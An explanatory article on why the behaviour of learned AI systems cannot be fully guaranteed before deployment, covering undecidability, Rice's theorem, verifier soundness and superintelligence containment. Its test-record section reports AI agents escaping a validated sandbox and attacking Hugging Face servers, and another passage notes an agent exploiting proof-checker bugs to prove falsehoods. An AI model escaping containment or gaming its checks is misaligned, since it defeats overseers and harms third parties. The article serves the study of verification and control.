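# Limits on Predicting the Behavior of Learned Systems Before Deployment

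## What it means to guarantee behavior before deployment

A pre-deployment guarantee is a claim, made before a system goes into use, about everything the system will do under stated conditions. Engineers can guarantee the behavior of some conventional software because a person wrote its rules and other people can reason about them. Most current AI systems are learned instead. Their behavior comes from parameters, often billions of numbers, that a training process adjusted step by step until the outputs on example data were good. Nobody wrote the rules such a system follows, but its developers still have to say something about its behavior before they release it.

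How much anyone can guarantee about a system's behavior before deployment depends partly on mathematics. The theory of computation shows that no method can answer certain questions about every program, and that other questions may take too long to answer in practice. Software engineers have worked within these limits for decades and still get useful guarantees by proving weaker claims or writing programs that are easier to check. How well their methods work on neural networks depends a good deal on exactly what the guarantee claims.

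### Three kinds of claim

Strictly speaking, only a claim about every allowed input guarantees a system's behavior before deployment. Suppose a company wants to release a coding assistant that can create and delete files. The company might report that the assistant completed 10,000 test tasks without deleting a file outside the project folder, but this describes only those runs. It might also use statistics to estimate that the assistant will delete an outside file in fewer than one in a thousand tasks like the ones its customers send. This estimate extends beyond the tests, but only to tasks from the same source. A guarantee would be the claim that no task, including one written by an attacker, will make the assistant delete a file outside the folder.

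People easily mistake a good test record for a guarantee. Kang and Kim (2026) discuss an example in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents based on an unreleased research model in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with the production safeguards switched off. The company had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents chained several previously unknown vulnerabilities and got out through the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its production servers. None of the tests the sandbox had passed covered the route the agents took.

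A system's failure rate depends on where its inputs come from. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles, as long as it keeps driving in the same conditions. The estimate may stop holding if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical method that bounds the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. In its basic form, this method also assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as users' inputs.

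### Specifications, verifiers and certificates

Guaranteeing a system's behavior requires a specification, which is a precise statement of the required behavior in a form a machine can check. For example, "no run deletes a file outside the project folder" can be turned into a specification, but "treat the user's files with care" is too vague as it stands.

For many of the things people want from AI, nobody knows how to write a specification. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, asks when a network that classifies pictures of animals is correct. Presumably it is correct when it labels dogs as dogs, but a mathematical definition of which grids of pixels show a dog is extremely hard to write, and anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore turn to properties they can state, such as robustness, which means that no small change to a given picture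 changes its label. Harm to people is even harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a specification about harm needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and any proof then holds only relative to that model.

Most useful specifications express semantic properties, which concern what a program does rather than how its text is written. "Never deletes a file" is one example. A scanner can quickly check that the text does not contain the word *delete*, but a program that passes can still delete files by assembling the command from pieces while it runs. Many different texts can also produce the same behavior. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) mentions that a simple way to make them is to add parts that the program never reaches.

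A verifier is a procedure that tries to establish that a system meets a specification. It is sound if it never approves a system that fails the specification, and complete if it can prove every true claim of the kind it checks. A verifier can trivially be sound by rejecting every program, or complete by approving every program. When a verifier can't have both properties, soundness matters more, because an incomplete verifier rejects some good programs while an unsound one approves some bad ones. Soundness can fail even in highly trusted tools. Kang and Kim report that one 2026 release of Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, fixed three soundness issues. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to find two separate ways of proving a falsehood.

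A certificate is finite, machine-checkable evidence for a claim. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) compares it to a receipt that is quick to check, even though the search for one may never end. If a program performs a forbidden operation, the number of the step at which it does so is a certificate of that fact, because a machine can check it by running the program to that step.

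Clean runs cannot certify that a program *never* performs the operation, because they don't cover the runs that have not happened. The usual solution is an invariant, which Kang and Kim describe as a property of the program's state that holds in every starting state, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. For the coding assistant's file handler, the invariant might be "every file in the deletion queue lies inside the project folder". A checker needs to examine only single states and single steps, and induction extends the result to runs of any length on any input.

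### Safety and liveness

Only some requirements say that something must never happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard account of how these differ from other requirements. It models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

A safety property is a requirement that some bad event never happens, such as the program deleting a file outside a given folder. A run that violates the property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation. Restoring the file from a backup, for example, doesn't change the fact that the program deleted it. In Alpern and Schneider's formal version, every run that violates a safety property has some finite beginning with no acceptable continuation.

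"Eventually answers every request" is a liveness property, a requirement that some good event eventually happens. Any finite run of a program can be continued in a way that meets such a requirement. A user who has waited a year for an answer has not seen a violation, because the answer may still come. A log of what a program did can therefore prove that it violated a safety property, but never that it violated a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns this example into a safety property, "answers every request within ten seconds", because a log can show that ten seconds passed without an answer.

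Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. An example is "the assistant eventually answers, and deletes nothing before it does". The ban on early deletions is a safety property, and proving it calls for an invariant. The requirement to answer eventually is a liveness property, and proving it typically calls for a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink forever. The theorem does not cover requirements that compare runs. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a rule that a published report must read the same whichever of two secrets the program holds. Finding a violation of that rule requires comparing at least two runs.

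AI researchers mostly use "safety" more broadly than "safety property", to mean the most important requirements of any form. Dalrymple and colleagues say they use the word this way.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple function to each result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and the constants.

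Bollig gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its first layer computes three numbers:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

The output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃. For the inputs 3 and 2, the first layer gives 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3. This network always returns the larger of its two inputs, because h₂ − h₃ equals x₂, and h₁ adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger.

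Bollig's other network has the same shape and less friendly weights:

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂), h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

Its output is 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07. Bollig works out the first three rows below, and the fourth follows from the same weights.

| Inputs | Larger input | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 3 | 3.049 |
| 4, 9 | 9 | 9.026 |
| 4, 93 | 93 | 92.79 |
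| −5, −10 | −5 | 5.07 |

Anyone who tried only the first three pairs would conclude that this network also finds the larger number, give or take a small error. But it always fails when both inputs are negative, because ReLU never returns a negative number and the three weights in the output formula are all positive, so the output cannot fall below 0.07. This argument is a proof because it covers every possible input. The proof is not written in the list of weights, so somebody had to think of the question first and then find the argument.

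The weights of a large network fix its output for every input, and a developer who has them can routinely compute the output for any one input. But the developer needs to know how the network will behave on inputs nobody has run. Each ReLU either passes its sum along or returns zero, and each combination of these gives its own formula from input to output. Three ReLUs allow at most 8 combinations and a hundred allow at most about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one at a time. There is also no good general theory. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there is "no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

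### Language models and agents

A language model is a much larger network, with more elaborate layers, that works on text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes the tokens so far and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a program uses them to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a 500-token reply requires running the network 500 times. Because the pick is usually random, the same prompt can produce different replies. A developer can make the reply repeatable by always picking the most likely token, but this doesn't make it easier to predict.

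There are far too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but an attacker has no reason to avoid those.

An agent is a language model in a loop with software that lets it act. The software reads the model's text, carries out the commands in it, such as running a program or opening a web page, and adds the results to the text the model reads in the next round. Many agents also keep notes or files as memory between sessions. Li and colleagues count the whole record of an agent's session, including tool calls, as its output, and let the input include the state of the environment as well as the task.

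With an agent, a guarantee for "every allowed input" has to cover far more. Inputs include any web page the agent opens during a session, even one written after the agent's release. The agent's actions also change the files it encounters later, so one odd choice early in a session can lead to situations that no test covered. An agent may also have no fixed last step, unlike the small networks above, which finish after two layers. This makes it hard to guarantee that something "never" or "eventually" happens.

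### What a computer can settle, and at what cost

A type of question is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right answer. For example, a procedure can determine whether any whole number is prime, but none can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, which is known as the halting problem. Pérez-Acle stresses that decidability requires only that the procedure finish, however long it takes. Bollig proves that it is decidable whether a ReLU network meets a specification in linear arithmetic, but warns that a verification method also has to scale to networks with millions of parameters.

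Computer scientists sort decidable problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. If the time grows as the cube of the length, doubling the length multiplies the time by eight. If the time doubles with every added symbol, adding a hundred symbols multiplies it by about 10^30, which makes the answer impractical to compute.

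The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a machine can check in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find them quickly. Fortnow's example is a search through Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Given 300 names, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find the names that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

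A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it. The friends problem, with the size of the group as part of the input, is complete for NP, or NP-complete, and so are a great many others. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all. (This "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of a verifier.)

Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was 96% confident that none exists. Many theorists had also assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which one well-known NP-complete problem about logical formulas needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. The refutation changes little in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates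 that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, however, and Fortnow allows that P and NP could differ while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about.

Much of neural network verification is a reachability problem, which means determining whether any allowed input makes the system produce a given kind of output. If such an input exists, it serves as proof, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A developer who wants a guarantee needs to show that no such input exists, and for NP-complete problems nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of a "no" answer.

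## Why no procedure can judge every program

No procedure can answer certain questions about programs in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. Kang and Kim note that his own version concerned printing: no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. Asking whether a program will ever print a symbol is close to asking whether it will ever delete a file, and most impossibility results about AI safety are Turing's theorem with another action in place of printing.

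### The halting problem

A program's text is a string of characters, so one program can read another's text as input, as compilers and virus scanners do. A program can also receive its own text as input.

Suppose someone offers a procedure D that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and answers either "stops" or "runs forever". With D, anyone could write a short program G, which takes the text of a program as its input and works as follows:

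1. Run D to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
2. If D answers "stops", loop forever.
3. If D answers "runs forever", stop.

When G is run on its own text, it loops forever if D answers that it stops, and stops if D answers that it runs forever. Either way, D is wrong about G. The only assumption about D is that it always finishes with an answer, so every such procedure is wrong about at least one program.

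Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. Imagine an infinite table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether the row's program stops on the column's text. The diagonal holds the cells where a program runs on its own text. G does the opposite of what the diagonal records, so it differs from every row in at least one cell. But if G were a program, it would have its own row. So G can't exist, and since G is only D plus a few lines, D can't exist either.

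A computer can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. Pérez-Acle calls a class of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually answers "yes" for every program in the class and never does so for a program outside it, though it may run forever on those outside. The programs that stop on a given input are confirmable, but the programs that run forever on it are not. If they were, a computer could alternate between the two confirming procedures, one step at a time, and one of them would always answer eventually, which would solve the halting problem.

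A more intelligent judge would face the same limit. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that an intelligent machine is still a physical device, and that nothing in known physics lets a device compute a function that an ordinary computer cannot. This thesis is well supported, but it is not a theorem. Random guessing doesn't help either. Pérez-Acle shows that a randomized judge with at least a two-thirds chance of being right about each program could be converted into one that is always right.

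Kang and Kim prove a related result about AI systems that look for security flaws. In their model, a learned system proposes attacks on a program, a checker tries each one, and the search returns "no flaw" after a set number of failures. The search wrongly returns "no flaw" for infinitely many programs, however good the learned system is. A better system finds more of the flaws in the same number of attempts, but its failure to find one still doesn't prove that the program has none.

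### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs compute. A program computes a partial function, which has an output for each input on which the program stops and none for the rest. A property of these functions is trivial if every computable partial function has it or none does. Rice proved, as Fox sets out, that such a property is decidable if and only if it is trivial.

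The property has to be semantic, meaning that two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. "Returns the larger of its two inputs" is semantic, but "has at most 100 states" is not, and a procedure can decide it by counting. Speed isn't semantic either, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. The programs also have to come from a language that can express any computation. The theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about every program in that language. Fox stresses that it does not rule out establishing the property for a particular program.

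Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof. Choose a property that is not trivial, and suppose that a program that never answers anything lacks it. (If such a program has the property, the same argument works with "has" and "lacks" exchanged.) Since the property is not trivial, some program Q has it. Now take any program M and any input w, and write a new program that treats its own input in two steps:

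1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. If M finishes, run Q on the new program's input and return Q's answer.

If M stops on w, the new program computes the same function as Q and so has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never produces an output and lacks the property. A procedure that judged the property correctly for every program would therefore determine whether M stops on w. This requires only writing the new program and giving it to the procedure as input, without running it.

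### From stopping to safety

Rice's theorem is about outputs, while many safety requirements are about actions such as deleting a file. The same method works for actions. Take any program M and any input w, and write a program S with these two steps:

1. Simulate M on w in isolation, so that nothing M does has any effect outside the simulation.
2. If the simulation finishes, delete a file outside the project folder.

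Suppose a program S runs another program M on input w in isolation, then deletes a file outside the project folder. S violates the requirement "never delete a file outside the project folder" exactly when M stops on w. A checker that judged every program correctly against this requirement would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. The isolation is necessary because M might otherwise delete such a file itself, making S unsafe even if M never stopped. Pérez-Acle takes the construction from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016).

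A program of this kind can be short and easy to read. Pérez-Acle's example checks in turn whether each even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that is not, it "opens the safe", his name for a forbidden operation. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program is therefore safe exactly when the conjecture is true, and as of November 2026 nobody had proved or disproved it.

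Pérez-Acle ran this program with limits of up to a million steps. It checked every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed shut. In the same test, a similar program built on the false claim that every square is below one million opened the safe at step 1,001. But a longer test of the Goldbach program would not have helped, since nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of the conjecture, in which the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors each. That proof doesn't settle whether the program is safe, because the program checks for primes.

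### What watching can confirm

Pérez-Acle's first theorem covers three requirements and settles, for each, whether violations are confirmable and whether compliance is.

| Requirement | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never performs the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publishes the same report whichever of two secrets it holds | No | No |
| Eventually answers every input | No | No |

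The first row follows from program S. Running a program eventually exposes any violation, but a procedure that confirmed every safe program would also confirm that M never stops.

No one can always confirm that a program leaks its secret, even when it does. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that publishes "0" at once if its secret is 0. If its secret is 1, it first simulates a machine M on input w and publishes "0" only if the simulation finishes. In this model the observer sees only what the program publishes, not when, so the program leaks its secret only if M runs forever and the second report stays empty. But an observer can never be sure that the report will stay empty and is not just late. Confirming that a program keeps its secret is no easier, because a program that simulates M and publishes its secret only if M finishes will keep the secret exactly when M runs forever.

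For similar reasons, no procedure can determine for every program whether it answers every input. If a program simulates M before every answer, it never answers anything when M runs forever, and waiting for any finite time can't establish this. To show that compliance can't always be confirmed either, Pérez-Acle uses a program that takes a number n and simulates M for n steps. If M has finished by then, the program loops forever, and otherwise it answers 0. It therefore answers every input exactly when M never stops. Even after a million answers, a user can't rule out that M stops at some later step, in which case the program would loop forever on every input at least as large as that step number.

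His second theorem covers every rule that depends only on what a program visibly does. Such a rule divides programs into those it permits and those it forbids. Membership in a group is confirmable exactly when a computer can list a set of finite records such that a program belongs to the group if and only if its behavior begins with one of those records. "Opens the safe" meets this condition because a record that ends with the safe opening is enough to confirm it. "On this task, writes a log entry before changing any file" also meets it, which makes it a useful form for a requirement. "Never opens the safe" does not, because any record of good behavior so far also fits a program that opens the safe next.

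The theorem has a consequence similar to that of Rice's theorem. Any rule that permits some programs and forbids others must either permit or forbid a program that runs forever and does nothing visible. Whichever group this silent program belongs to, no procedure can confirm every program in that group, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later. So no procedure can confirm both all the compliant programs and all the violations for any such rule.

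Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given verifier misses. For any sound verifier that accepts certificates of safety, the program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if the verifier accepts one. (A theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that a program can include its own text.) If the verifier accepted a certificate for this program, it would have approved an unsafe program, which a sound verifier never does. So it accepts none, the search never ends and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the verifier. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple verifiers, and the additional code was between 938 and 949 characters each time.

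However, anyone who knows that the verifier is sound has just proved that this program is safe. They can add it to the list of approved programs and get a better verifier, which will miss a different safe program. Every sound verifier misses some safe program, but there is no safe program that they all miss. If the Goldbach program is safe, for example, then a verifier that approves only that program is sound, though nobody can yet show that it is.

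### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues applied these ideas to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They considered whether anyone could strictly contain such an agent, which means ensuring that it never harms people. A universal machine can carry out any program whose text it receives, and they assumed that a superintelligence would include every program such a machine can run. Strict containment would then require predicting the results of arbitrary programs, and they concluded that this is impossible in theory as well as in practice.

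*Superintelligence cannot be contained* appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021 and received a lot of press attention. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, objects to the popular reading that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. It mainly argues that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved far larger programs correct, including an operating system. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

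In this disagreement, Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the fact that every procedure misjudges some program, while CSER relies on the fact that some programs can be proved safe. The two facts are compatible, but they matter to different people. A gatekeeper who has to judge whatever programs arrive needs a procedure that works for all of them, but no such procedure exists. A developer who can choose what to build needs only one useful program and a proof that it is safe.

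Undecidability does not apply to a single program. The program is either safe or not, so one of two trivial procedures, "always answer safe" and "always answer unsafe", must be right about it. The hard part is finding out which, and that takes a proof. One example involves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. It has a long-known equivalent form that a computer can check one whole number at a time. A program that searches for a counterexample to this form, and opens the safe if it finds one, used to be in the same position as the Goldbach program. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the hypothesis, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports. This program is now provably safe, but the halting problem remains undecidable.

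CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Pérez-Acle's experiments partly support this. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs he could classify, which were all but a few, a 128-step test caught every unsafe one. He concludes that the obstruction comes from programs written to defeat the checker and rarely from ordinary ones.

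A trained network is one particular program, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about it. The network isn't random, but nobody wrote it with a proof in mind either, and nothing guarantees that anyone can find one. CSER accepts that AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice.

### Traits outside Rice's theorem

Fox challenges Alfonseca and colleagues on different grounds. He accepts that the question is about every machine but disputes that Rice's theorem covers the traits people care about. The theorem applies only to semantic traits, and Fox argues that containment also depends on how a machine computes. His example is a machine that writes a secret in its memory, erases it, and then does exactly what a harmless machine would do. The two machines compute the same function, but someone who watches the first one's memory learns the secret.

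Fox also conjectures that a machine must answer within some time limit to be intelligent or moral. He suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question. Similarly, a self-driving bus that has one second to avoid going over a cliff is not acting morally if it deliberates for longer. If he is right, intelligence and morality are not semantic properties, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them, and whether they are decidable remains open.

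Fox is right that Rice's theorem alone does not settle these cases, but he also points out that traits outside the theorem can still be undecidable. One example is "stops on every input and has an even number of characters in its text". Rice's theorem does not cover this trait because it depends on the program's text. But adding a blank to a program of odd length makes the length even without changing what the program does, so a procedure that decided the trait could also be used to determine whether any given program stops on every input.

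Time limits don't help much either. If some machine has the trait in question, Pérez-Acle's program, which answers only while M keeps running, can be adapted to imitate that machine. For an input of length n, the new machine simulates M on w for n steps. If M has finished by then, the new machine loops forever. Otherwise it answers as the original machine would. When M never stops, the new machine behaves like the original with a short delay. When M does stop, the new machine fails to answer any input beyond a certain length and so breaks every time limit. If the short delay doesn't remove the trait, the new machine has it exactly when M never stops, so the trait is undecidable. Fox's objection therefore rules out one proof of undecidability, but for most traits of the kind he describes, a direct reduction from the halting problem replaces it.

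### Arbitrary models and systems that rewrite themselves

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make the same kind of argument as the one about program G, with alignment in place of stopping. They assume that people have already expressed what they want as a judge, a program that reads an input and an output and approves or rejects the output. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. Given any verifier meant to determine whether a model is aligned, they construct a model that runs the verifier on its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model gives a bad output for at least one input, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it gives only good outputs.

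Melo and colleagues stress that the result concerns arbitrary models, and they do not conclude that aligned AI is impossible. They recommend building models from parts that already have proofs. Although their title suggests otherwise, they agree with CSER about what the theorem leaves open.

Gumbau Mezquita considers systems that rewrite themselves, with a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He proves that, under certain conditions, no procedure can determine for every program whether one rewriting step leaves its status as safe or unsafe unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

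That conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which applies only if a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe. This excludes prohibitions such as "never delete a file outside the project folder", which a program can obey by doing nothing. The paper's own example doesn't support the conclusion either. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rewriting step removes every answer except the one for input 0. Nobody can determine for every program whether the rewrite will change its status, because nobody can determine for every program whether it is safe to begin with. But a developer who already knows that a program is safe can predict that the rewrite will make it unsafe.

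Some systems never stop changing but are still easy to certify. If version 1 answers every input with the number 1, version 2 with the number 2, and so on, each version computes a new function, but every version clearly answers every input.

If a system can replace itself with any program, then predicting whether its successor will be safe is the same problem as judging every program. The undecidability comes from the unrestricted choice of successor, so a system limited to successors of some checkable kind may avoid it.

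Gumbau Mezquita also responds to the objection that real computers are finite. He accepts that a procedure can in principle check one fixed finite system, but uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary requirement holds across all possible finite configurations. A developer who releases one system on known hardware doesn't need to answer that larger question.

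### Systems that can run any program

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated a weakness in CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs. A general AI system may be one particular program and still run arbitrary programs as subroutines, so predicting its behavior would require predicting theirs. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that a capable system would mostly run programs that are likely to finish and help with its task. It also points out that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, yet nobody calls people unpredictable in principle.

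This answer is weaker for current agents than it was for the systems of 2021. Coding agents routinely write and run their own programs and run other people's, and they would be much less useful if they couldn't. Their next action often depends on the result. The instruction "Run the test suite and, when it finishes, delete the old backups" has the same form as program S, with the test suite in place of M. Melo and colleagues also note that a language model with a limit on reply length always stops, but an agent that calls the same model in a loop may not.

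Still, running arbitrary programs doesn't by itself make a guarantee undecidable. Suppose a coding assistant runs any program a user sends and lets it delete any file. The claim that no task can make the assistant delete a file outside the project folder is then false, and a user can show this by sending a program that deletes one. Suppose instead that the assistant deletes nothing itself and runs every program in a sandbox that blocks access to outside files. If the sandbox has no flaws, the claim is true whatever the programs do, and a proof needs to cover only the assistant's own file handling and the sandbox. Program S's first step likewise simulates M in isolation, so this step deletes no outside files, whatever program M is. S is hard to judge only because of its second step, which deletes a file if M finishes running.

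The problem becomes undecidable again if the developer chooses a middle option and lets the assistant run programs with access to outside files only if they won't delete any. Someone or something must then check each program before it runs. The assistant is still one fixed program, but the question now covers every program it might receive, and here the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues is correct. Pérez-Acle's results apply in full as long as the programs can express any computation, have no time limit, and need checkable evidence to be approved. Any such checker will reject some safe programs, approve some unsafe ones, or never reach an answer for some.

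## Finite machines, time limits and computational irreducibility

The theorems on undecidability assume unlimited time and memory, and real computers have neither. Every question about a finite machine is decidable, because the machine has a finite number of states and a checker can go through them all. But for most real machines this check would take far longer than the age of the universe, so decidability alone doesn't make the theorems irrelevant in practice, although some people conclude that it does.

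### Counting the states of a machine

Each bit of memory can be 0 or 1, so adding a bit doubles the number of possible states, and a machine with m bits has up to 2^m of them. (Memory here means everything that affects what the machine does next, including its place in the program.) Without outside input, each state determines the next, so a machine that returns to an earlier state repeats the same loop forever. It can't run for more than 2^m steps without returning to one. As Pérez-Acle points out, a checker can therefore determine for certain whether an m-bit program will ever open the safe by running it for 2^m steps, because a program that hasn't opened the safe by then never will.

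Checking every state is practical only for very small machines. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 machines of a simple three-state type and found 1,850 safe and 894 unsafe. At a billion steps per second, however, 2⁶⁴ steps take 584 years and 2¹⁰⁰ steps take about 40 trillion years, and an ordinary laptop has more than 100 billion bits of memory. If the machine also receives input while it runs, one state can lead to several others, and the checker has to follow them all. The question is still decidable, because a machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states.

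A program can have a huge number of states and still be easy to predict. A program that counts to 2¹⁰⁰ and then opens the safe would take trillions of years to do it, but anyone who reads the program can see how it will end. Pérez-Acle's theorem on time limits shows that no checker can work out the result of every program from its text without running it.

### Checking a program against a deadline

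Many real systems limit how long a program may run. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs for its users, limits the computation in every transaction. With such a limit, the requirement becomes that the program does not open the safe within its first T steps. This is decidable, because a checker can run the program for T steps and see whether the safe opens. The remaining question is whether a faster checker can always be right.

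Suppose someone offers a checker D, which reads a program's text and a number T and answers "safe" or "unsafe" for the first T steps. For any T, an opponent can write a program that contains a copy of D and works as follows:

1. Run D on this program's own text, with the limit T.
2. If D answers "safe", open the safe.
3. If D answers "unsafe", stop.

If D answers with time to spare, it is wrong, because the program opens the safe before step T if the answer is "safe" and never opens it if the answer is "unsafe". D can be right only if it takes so long that the program reaches step T before it can act on the answer. The correct answer is then "safe", because the requirement doesn't cover what the program does after step T.

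The argument resembles the one for the halting problem, but with a deadline D can exist. It just has to be slow. Let t be the number of steps D takes on this program and ℓ the length of the input it reads. Let c be the factor by which D slows down when it runs inside another program, and c₀ the few steps the program needs to act on the answer. On a machine where c is constant, Pérez-Acle's bound is

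c(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀

Since ℓ and c₀ are small, t is at least about T/c. If D runs ten times slower inside the program and the limit is a million steps, D needs about 100,000 steps of its own. But the program's text stays short, because only the number T in it changes with the limit, and doubling T adds one binary digit. So no checker that is always right can run in time polynomial in the length of its input.

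Setting T to 2^m in the theorem answers the objection about finite machines. Any checker that is always right about a program's first 2^m steps needs on the order of 2^m steps itself for some programs only a fixed multiple of m bits long. A checker that is always right about m-bit programs must also use roughly m bits of memory or more. If the checker and the few extra lines fitted into m bits, the opponent's program would itself be an m-bit program, and the checker would be wrong about it.

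Pérez-Acle tested the construction on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the whole program up to the limit was right every time, and it took one step more than the limit. The other seven were wrong every time, including those that searched the text for the forbidden operation or rejected every program. With a limit of 1,024, for example, one of the seven ran the program for 512 steps, found no violation and approved it, but the program opened the safe at step 515.

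Instead of checking a program in advance, a developer can run it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation, which takes about T steps. The theorem implies that an advance check that always gives the right answer can't be much faster in the worst case. Faster checks exist, but each must sometimes make a mistake or give no verdict.

The theorem limits how quickly a checker can reach a verdict by itself. It leaves open whether every correct verdict has a short certificate that a machine can check quickly. Pérez-Acle notes that if every correct "safe" or "unsafe" verdict had such a certificate, every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time would be in NP, which has been neither proved nor disproved.

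### Random programs and opponents' programs

Unlike ordinary programs, the programs in these proofs all contain the checker they defeat. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length, and these were much easier to judge. About 1.6% were unsafe, and he measured how many of those a test would miss if it ran each program for a fixed number of steps.

| Length of the test | Unsafe programs missed |
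|---|---|
| 8 steps | 0% of those with 4 instructions, rising to 30.2% of those with 24 |
| 16 steps | up to 2.9% |
| 32 steps | up to 0.2% |
| 64 steps | two programs in all |
| 128 steps or more | none |

Most unsafe programs opened the safe almost at once. The median opening came between step 2 and step 6 at every length, and the latest came at step 123. But a program that waits longer is easy to write. A program that counts down from a number d before opening the safe opens it at step 2d + 3, so a countdown from 63 gets past the 128-step test. The random programs could load only the numbers 0 to 7, and a countdown from 7 opens the safe at step 17.

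For some requirements, a longer test doesn't help even with random programs. Pérez-Acle also tested whether each program published the same report regardless of which of two secrets it held. The test wrongly rejected 5,433 compliant programs after 1,024 steps and 5,434 after 4,096. These programs all published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, one report was longer than the other.

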